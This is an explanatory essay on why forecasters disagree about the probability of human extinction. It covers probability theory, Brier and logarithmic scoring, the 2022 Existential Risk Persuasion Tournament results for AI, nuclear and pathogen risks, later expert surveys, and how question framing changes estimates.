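# Why forecasters disagree about the probability of human extinction

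## What is an extinction-risk forecast, and how are ordinary forecasts judged?

An extinction-risk forecast is an estimate of the probability that humans will go extinct before a stated date, often 2100. Some forecasts cover all causes, while others cover one danger, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an asteroid or artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters include philosophers, specialists in particular dangers, heads of AI companies, and volunteers with a good record of predicting political events. Policy relies on such judgments even when nobody writes them down. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people debating AI and biological risk assume the danger is big enough to matter but rarely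 state the probability they start from.

People who state a probability of extinction disagree about it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Karger's institute ran in 2022, specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and skilled generalists put it at 1%. Some other comparisons show far wider gaps. Settling such a dispute would require a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones, which meteorologists have had for weather forecasts since 1950.

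### Credence and frequency

One natural reading of "a 30% chance of rain" is that it rains on three in ten days like this one. *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the simplest version of this view, finite frequentism. It defines the probability of an attribute as the share of actual cases that have it within a reference class (the set of cases one chooses to count). This causes a problem when the class has only one member. A coin tossed once and then melted down has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it was. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and Hájek's examples of unrepeatable events include the 2020 presidential election and Kennedy's assassination. Larger classes raise the problem of which class to use. Hájek's own chance of living to 80 depends on whether one counts him among men,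 non-smokers or philosophy professors, and the frequencies do not show which class is right.

Human extinction this century would be a one-off event, so a probability for it has to be a credence, a person's degree of belief. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined credences in terms of bets. Your credence in an event is $p$ if you would either buy or sell, for $p$ units, a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 5% that a certain treaty will collapse thinks five cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it does.

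A person's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, nobody should think extinction by 2050 more likely than extinction by 2100, since the first entails the second. Someone whose credences break these laws will accept a set of bets, each at a price she thinks fair, that together lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. But coherence is a weak requirement. Orthodox subjectivists add only a rule for updating on new evidence, and Hájek notes that the result permits beliefs that people would normally call crazy. Two forecasters can both be coherent even if one gives extinction a probability of 0.01% and the other 40%.

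So coherence alone will not settle an argument about extinction. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who did much to found the theory of credence in the 1920s, proposed a further test for habits of belief. Suppose a person always believes, with the same degree of confidence, that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. Ramsey held that the best degree of confidence is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. Frequency is used here to check credences, no longer to define them, and the modern practice of scoring forecasts grows out of much the same idea.

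### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

A credence also needs a definite event to attach to, and in this field three different events go by similar names.

*Extinction* means the end, or near end, of the human population. The XPT drew the line at fewer than 5,000 people alive.

*Existential catastrophe* covers both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In their 2023 study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues counted a collapse if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years without a break, kept either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million.

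In the XPT, a *global catastrophe* is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which at today's population would be over 800 million deaths. Other writers use different thresholds. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites one definition that requires only 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage.

A plague that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not lead to extinction if the survivors rebuilt. The probabilities of catastrophe and extinction can differ greatly. On Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, the forecast is 1% for human extinction by 2100 (jzima, 2017) and 35% for the population falling by at least 10% within any five years before 2100. One person can consistently hold both views, though someone who read the two figures in separate newspaper articles might think they came from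 an optimist and a pessimist.

This mistake is easy to make in public discussion of AI. When people in the industry quote their "p(doom)", some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. That range neither contradicts nor supports a 1% forecast of extinction. It also doesn't fit the definition of existential catastrophe that Rosenberg and colleagues used. Their definition would exclude a world in which machines governed several billion prosperous people, even though humans would have lost control.

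### Questions, outcomes and calibration

A forecast on an ordinary subject begins with a question that leaves little room for argument afterwards. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* gives an example from a forecasting competition: would the Turkish government release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan from prison before 1 April 2013? Öcalan was still in prison on that date, so the question "resolved", as forecasters say, to "no", and the organisers could score everyone who had answered it. Such questions are harder to write for bigger events. For the XPT's question on nuclear catastrophe, the organisers had to decide whether to count deaths in a nuclear winter. They decided to count them, and a panel of experts was to rule on disputed cases.

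If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten. It takes many forecasts to tell which. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. In an early check of calibration, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained on 7% of the occasions when the stated chance was below 20%, and on only half of those when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones, but they were overconfident when they predicted rain.

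A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. For yes-or-no events, sharp forecasts are those with probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A single score should reward both calibration and sharpness.

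### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Brier had a practical worry as well. Under the scoring systems of his day, a forecaster could often do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what he thought the weather would do. He proposed a score based on squared errors. For yes-or-no events, forecasters now usually write it as

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Complete confidence in the right answers earns 0, complete confidence in the wrong ones earns 1, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

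Brier's original version adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so its values are twice as large. He applied it to ten actual forecasts from a period when it rained three times. They scored 0.19, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The difference measures what the forecasters knew beyond how often it rained overall.

The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$. With probability $q$ she expects the penalty $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise $p^2$, so her expected score is

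$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Her report doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is smallest when $p = q$, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never improve her expected score by reporting something other than her belief, and strictly proper if doing so always makes her expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to 1952. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson compare the Brier score with a linear score that is not proper. The linear penalty is $|p - x|$, the distance between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $x$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the event has probability $q$, her expected penalty is $q + p(1-2q)$, which keeps falling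 as $p$ falls whenever $q$ is below one half. A forecaster who believed in a 5% chance of disaster would therefore get the best expected score by reporting zero.

The other common proper score is logarithmic:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[x_i\log p_i + (1-x_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome of each question. It differs most from the Brier score at extreme probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic penalties (using natural logarithms) are 4.6 and 9.2. Someone who had said zero would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty. This difference matters for extinction risk because many of the estimates are below 1%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*,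 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) list finding scoring rules that give people a reason to make fine distinctions between such small probabilities as one of the field's problems.

Comparing forecasters' scores fairly also requires that they answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that otherwise the comparison confuses a forecaster's skill with the subject's predictability. For example, a mediocre weather forecaster in a desert can score better than an excellent one on a stormy coast. This is why researchers hold tournaments, which give every forecaster the same questions.

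### Superforecasters and domain experts

The best-known tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to forecast hundreds of events like those intelligence analysts face. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* mentions questions about naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The groups could use any method, and the one with the lowest Brier score won.

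The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the competition using forecasts from volunteers around the world. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's lead over the simple average of the crowd to training against common biases, working in teams and prediction markets, better formulas for combining forecasts, and selecting the best forecasters. Mellers et al. also randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions during the competition to test which of these measures helped.

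After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, together in elite teams, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that their accuracy held up two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics. That is good evidence of real skill, because people who had reached the top by luck would have dropped back towards the average the next year. It is less clear how much of the skill belongs to the individuals, since they now worked with other top forecasters, and they shared more news and asked their teammates more questions than other participants did.

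In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) writes that the project's questions generally concerned events more than a month away, and most of them resolved within twelve months. A superforecaster is therefore a generalist with a proven record on questions that resolve within a year or two. No tournament has run long enough to test anyone on events eighty years away.

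The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits both generalist forecasters and domain experts, meaning specialists in one of the dangers, with "distinctive claims to knowledge" about the future. An expert's claim rests on understanding how things work, such as what makes a pathogen spread, how a false alarm might lead to a missile launch, or what happens when a company trains an AI system. She may foresee a danger that has no precedent for a generalist to count, but she usually lacks a scored record. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the government's tournaments ordinary volunteers were as accurate as experts in some domains, and perhaps more accurate. He added that this research did not look at the quality of people's explanations, and officials find an account of the mechanisms easier to act on than a number alone from strangers.

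### What sets extinction questions apart

Humanity has never died out, so there are no resolved cases for checking whether 5% forecasts of extinction came true 5% of the time. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the XPT, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there are limits to what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

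The answers also come too late to be useful. The Metaculus question on extinction resolves on 2 January 2100, when someone who answered it at age 40 in 2017 would be 122. Strictly confirming an unrecoverable collapse, as Rosenberg and colleagues define it, would take a million years. Forecasters in the IARPA tournaments, by contrast, learned their results within months and could adjust. Karger and colleagues consider slow feedback one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

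If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to record the outcome. Hájek describes a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could never have collected. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek concedes that a bet on an event no one can verify does not reveal a person's probability for it, because the price she will pay depends on whether she expects to receive the prize. De Finetti's ticket, which pays one dollar if the event happens, is therefore worthless for extinction, however likely extinction may be. The Brier score has the same problem. It normally encourages honest forecasts because a forecaster who reports probability $p$ is penalized by $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not. Nobody can apply the first penalty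 after an extinction, so a forecaster minimizes her penalty by reporting zero, whatever she believes.

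## How far apart are the estimates?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but forecasts are easy to compare with each other if people answered the same question. In the XPT, from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities for the same events under the same definitions, and could revise them after arguing in teams.

The experts were an unusual selection. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's questions on biology, warns that the biorisk experts do not represent their field. The institute reports that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives extinction risk a lot of attention, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and seven biorisk experts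 gave final answers on their own subjects.

The table gives medians, so half of each group answered higher and half lower. The AI figures come from a summary of that part of the tournament by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The nuclear figures come from the institute's own summary, and the pathogen figures come from Williams. Rows that don't name a specialism cover experts in general.

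| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| | Experts | – | – | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
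| Extinction from pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.012% |
| | Biorisk experts | – | – | 1.01% |
| Extinction from other natural causes, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| | Experts | – | – | 0.004% |
| Global catastrophe, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| | Experts | – | – | 20% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
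| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Global catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was the more likely cause of both.

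The superforecasters' medians for the four causes of extinction by 2100 add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The medians need not add up to the total, because each may come from a different person, and some forecasters presumably left room for unlisted causes.

### Percentage points and ratios

When the institute announced the results, it said the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measuring the gap in percentage points. For extinction by 2100, the gap is 2.6 points on AI and only half a point on nuclear weapons. But the AI experts' figure is 7.9 times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' figure is 7.4 times, so by ratio the two disagreements are almost the same size. The groups seem to nearly agree about nuclear extinction only because both gave it a low probability, and any two probabilities below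 1% are less than a percentage point apart, even if one is a thousand times the other.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the choice of measure depends on the decision being made. Ratios matter when someone multiplies a probability by the size of a loss. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.074% chance of extinction amounts to about 6 million expected deaths, and a 0.55% chance to 44 million. That difference could easily change how much a government ought to spend on prevention. Percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level. If the aim is to hold the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe under 5%, the superforecasters think it is already below that level, while the AI experts think it has to fall by more than half.

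The widest gap for 2100, measured by ratio, is over pathogens. The biorisk experts' estimate is 84 times the superforecasters', though there were only seven experts, and replacing a couple of them might have changed the figure a good deal. The gap is also hard to reconcile with Williams's finding that the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons. She suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimates with these narrower ones, or that the experts had in mind a route the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

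The two medians are practically identical for asteroids and other natural hazards. Karger considers this one of the tournament's most interesting results, because it suggests that experts don't give higher numbers for everything. Geological and astronomical records offer some guide to how often large asteroids strike the Earth, and he thinks both groups could work from such records.

The nuclear and AI gaps are similar in ratio but arise at different stages. Dividing a group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how often it expects a catastrophe to end in extinction. For nuclear weapons, the result is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. For AI, it is 18% and 25%. The nuclear experts gave a catastrophe only twice the probability that superforecasters did, but their implied probability that a catastrophe would leave almost no survivors was nearly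 four times as high. For AI, most of the gap is already present in the catastrophe estimates, where the experts' median is almost six times as high.

The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that the disagreement over nuclear risk has more to do with nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, than with the chance of war. Superforecasters and nuclear experts gave similar probabilities, 4% and 4.5%, that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. This fits the Institute's explanation, although only four of the nuclear experts answered.

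### Why the gap is widest for 2030

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The two groups disagree most about the near future, even though they should know most about it. This is partly because a small disagreement about dates can make a huge difference to the probability of something happening early.

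The experts' median date for advanced AI, as the tournament defined it, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Suppose two forecasters hold these views, each with a standard deviation of ten years, and agree on everything else, including that advanced AI would cause extinction soon after its arrival or not at all. The first gives advanced AI about a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, and the second gives it about 0.1%, so the first forecaster's probability of extinction by 2030 is about 40 times the second's. Both are nearly certain that advanced AI will arrive by 2100, so their estimates of the risk by then are the same.

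In the tournament, the two groups' estimates for 2100 still differed eightfold. Differing views on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive seem to explain little of that gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median for the same superforecasters was 0.225% without this assumption and 1% with it, while the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

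The date a technology arrives cannot explain the nuclear figures, because nuclear weapons already exist. Forecasters in 2022 were looking about eight years ahead to 2030 and 78 years ahead to 2100, so a constant yearly risk would make their estimates for 2100 nearly ten times those for 2030. Both groups' estimates of a nuclear catastrophe roughly fit this pattern, rising eightfold, and the experts' median stays at about twice the superforecasters'. For nuclear extinction, however, the superforecasters' estimate rises 74-fold and the experts' 27-fold, so the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from 20 to 7.

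Many of the superforecasters may have used 0.001% to mean "practically never", without comparing it carefully with their answer for 2100. This is likelier than that they expected nuclear war to become much deadlier, because they predicted only a small increase in the world's stock of warheads, from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. If they did use 0.001% this way, some of the 200-fold gap on AI in 2030 may also come from the different numbers people write down for events they regard as almost impossible.

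### The spread within each group

Estimates vary much more within each group than between the groups. The superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 differ by less than a factor of ten. Among the superforecasters alone, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding people who answered zero. Among the AI experts' estimates for 2030, the highest was about 10 billion times the lowest.

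A single extreme answer can widen a range like that. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, used a measure that ignores the extremes. He pooled the tournament's superforecasters and experts, removed the zeros, converted each answer to a yearly risk and divided the 95th percentile by the 5th. The ratio was 489,000 for extinction from AI and 5,760 for nuclear extinction. Over the whole period up to 2100, his range for AI runs from about one in a million to 37%.

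For natural hazards, Grilo's ratio was 66,500, which is larger than for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters and the experts had almost the same median on this question, but individuals in the tournament disagreed widely. The shared history of asteroid strikes may have brought the two medians together without doing much to narrow the range of individual estimates.

Grilo counted seven people out of 163 who answered zero for AI and ten out of 161 who answered zero for nuclear weapons, most of them superforecasters. Taken literally, an answer of zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind. Grilo supposes they meant only that the risk was astronomically low.

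The answers are so scattered that the choice of average matters more than the choice of group. The arithmetic mean of the yearly AI risks in Grilo's pooled data is 0.12%, and a few high answers account for most of it. The geometric mean, which in effect averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.0055%. The arithmetic mean is therefore 22 times the geometric mean, while the difference between superforecasters and AI experts is eightfold. The institute reports medians, which extreme answers barely affect, but medians alone give little indication of how much the participants disagreed.

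The tournament included about 15 people who study existential risk in general, and they agreed much more closely. Their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 lay within one or two orders of magnitude of each other. They may know the subject best, but they also belong to a small field, have read many of the same books and chose their careers partly because they thought the risk was high. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

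Published estimates from outside the tournament also vary widely. Hadshar's list of earlier figures for AI includes 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord and 0.0005% from Fodor, both for the period to 2120. Ord's figure covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a factor of 20,000.

### People who rate one risk high tend to rate the others high

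Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. This would be surprising if they had studied each danger separately, because whether engineers can make AI systems follow human intentions has no obvious bearing on how many crops would fail after a nuclear war.

Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. Someone who expects governments to respond badly to a crisis has a reason to worry about every kind of crisis. If that is right, evidence about AI alone will have a limited effect on her estimate, because the estimate rests partly on a view about institutions and human ingenuity that she held before she thought about AI.

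Some people may also be more willing than others to give very small probabilities, whatever the subject, and this would be enough to make estimates for different risks correlate. The risks also overlap, so a forecaster who expects AI to help terrorists design a virus should raise her estimates for both AI and pathogens. We can't tell from the correlation alone which of the three explanations is right, and all of them may contribute.

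The experts' other answers suggest that a gloomy temperament is at most part of the explanation. In her summary of the tournament's broader questions, Williams reports that the median expert expected humans to die out in the year 6261, and the median superforecaster in the year 15,000. Experts also predicted slightly less happiness among Americans in 2100 than superforecasters did. But they were more hopeful about democracy, expecting 55% of the world's population to live under autocracy in 2100, while superforecasters expected 65.5%. They also gave a self-sustaining space colony by 2100 a 12.5% chance, compared with the superforecasters' 3%. Perhaps the experts found dramatic change easier to believe in, whether good or bad. These comparisons are between groups, but the correlation is among individuals, so they can only hint at its cause.

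### Estimates since 2022

The XPT closed a month before ChatGPT was released. Later surveys asked different people about different events, so it is hard to tell whether opinion has shifted since.

Nuclear risk illustrates the problem. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a later study with 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The XPT's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The smaller disaster must be at least as likely as the larger one over the same period, and the five extra years can hardly explain the difference. Either the later panel was much more optimistic than the XPT's, or forecasters do not adjust their answers enough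 when the number of deaths in the question changes by a factor of 80.

The most recent figures on AI from a large panel come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. This time the experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

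| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

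A weighted average of these numbers is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried as AI has become far more capable. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. If the remaining cases have a risk between 2% and 10%, the weighted average is between 4% and 8%. This calculation is unreliable because medians from different questions don't combine this way, and the weights come from an earlier wave. LEAP also has a different panel of experts from the XPT, which drew heavily on people already interested in existential risk. The change in panel could account for the whole difference, or hide a rise in concern.

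Superforecasters on the LEAP panel are not always less worried about AI than the experts. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts. Someone can expect such an event and still think extinction very unlikely.

People who work on preventing existential catastrophe give far higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. This is 25 times the XPT superforecasters' estimate of extinction, but it includes disempowerment, which people could survive. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment. The organisers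 also invited people because they work on these risks, and few people who think the danger is one in a million choose that work. The survey is a fair guide to opinion in that community, but it is not evidence that forecasters in general have become more worried since 2022.

Some of the most prominent warnings include no probability. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems with human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *Sock puppets* (2026). His warning covers a much shorter period than most of these forecasts, and a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. Readers also can't tell whether he is more or less worried than the median respondent at the summit, because a "high" risk of such an event could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another.

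## How much does the way of asking change the answer?

The number a person gives can depend heavily on the scale offered, even though a number is more precise than a word like "high". The Forecasting Research Institute found the most striking evidence of this when it surveyed members of the public alongside the XPT.

### Percentages and odds

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Williams notes that most came from the UK and the US. Asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that he first wondered whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned by asking random people on the internet.

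The institute surveyed the same people again with a different form. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

| Public's median for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Size of the drop |
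|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The second set of answers is hard to take literally. The XPT's superforecasters and experts both put the risk from natural hazards alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times the public's second estimate for all causes together. But the first set may have no better basis. Karger thinks that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 5% and one in a million. If so, the public's first answers may be close to the experts' only by chance.

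He recalled an interview in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. She seems to have meant 15% to be reassuring, though it is five times the AI experts' median.

In another survey, the institute removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thinks they may have had no sense of the magnitudes, or may have wanted to say that the risk was very low and used the lowest number the form offered. If the second explanation is right, the answers show how people rank extinction against other unlikely events, but the numbers themselves mean little.

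The experiment cannot show what caused the drop, because the Forecasting Research Institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time. Readers of its announcement disagreed about the cause. One thought the scale mattered most, since people see odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. Another suspected the examples, and suggested separating the two effects by giving some people percentages with rare examples (0.0003% for lightning) and others odds with common ones, such as a die landing on five. The drop may also have come from asking the same people twice, since someone who says 5% and then receives a list of rare events may conclude that the researchers thought 5% was too high.

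Research on more familiar dangers suggests that the scale has an effect, though a much smaller one. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived the same risk as about 30 percentage points higher when they read it as "1 in x" than when they read it as a percentage. If 1 in 1,000 feels like more than 0.1%, a person with a vague sense that something is unlikely will need a larger X to express it. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people produced their own estimates, and the averages were sometimes lower when they answered in frequencies than in percentages. However, they used a slider that accepted only whole numbers, while the X in "1 in X" has no upper limit. An open-ended scale may therefore have contributed to the 750,000-fold drop, along with the examples.

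Odds do have a practical advantage for rare events. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Examples can also help, and they can raise estimates as well as lower them. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she revised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

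That was one person answering one question, and Karger didn't know whether examples help on average. In 2024 his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was testing this on questions with known answers. Forecasts from the first few hundred participants suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate answers than others. Karger hopes to apply the results to questions about extinction, though he admits that going from lightning to AI is a big leap. Lightning deaths are counted every year, and there is no comparable record for AI.

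### Would experts be as easy to move?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

The reader who had blamed the scale agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, their medians for extinction from AI by 2100 would fall from 0.38% and 3% to 0.00038% and 0.0003%. The two groups would then nearly agree, and both would rate the danger about as likely as death by lightning.

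Those drops are hypothetical, because the institute had not yet tried the second form on superforecasters or experts when Karger spoke to Rodriguez. Wording does affect AI experts' predictions of dates, though. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked for some forecasts as the year by which an event would have, for example, a 50% chance of having happened, and for others as the chance that it would happen within a set time, such as 25 years. Both wordings ask how the probability of the event rises over time, so the answers should agree. They differed on every prediction question, and the paper averaged them.

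Still, I wouldn't expect a drop anywhere near 750,000-fold from the tournament's participants, because the superforecasters gave tiny probabilities even when answering in percentages rather than odds. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

### Earlier estimates as anchors

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains the public's answers by anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to drift towards a number the person has just seen. In a classic experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. Seeing figures about lightning and presidents may have lowered the public's answers in the same way. Being asked for a percentage may have raised them, because the percentages people see in daily life are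 nearly always between 1 and 100.

The XPT also gave its participants anchors. Its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, of which four were exactly 5% and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' final median of 3% is not far from the most common figure. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others saw the highest published estimates as the most pessimistic respectable answers and didn't want to go above them. If so, the list would have held some estimates down.

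The superforecasters had the same material and gave a median of 0.38%. A shared anchor should bring the two groups' estimates closer together, so it can explain their disagreement only if it influenced one group less. The experts' estimates may also have been close to those on the list because many of the experts belonged to the community that had produced them. Giving half the participants a different list would help to distinguish anchoring from this explanation.

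The figures on such a list may not be independent either. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who guesses 5% for some new danger. A few colleagues defer to the guess, newcomers see several clever people who all say about 5%, and 5% comes to seem moderate. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might seem moderate instead.

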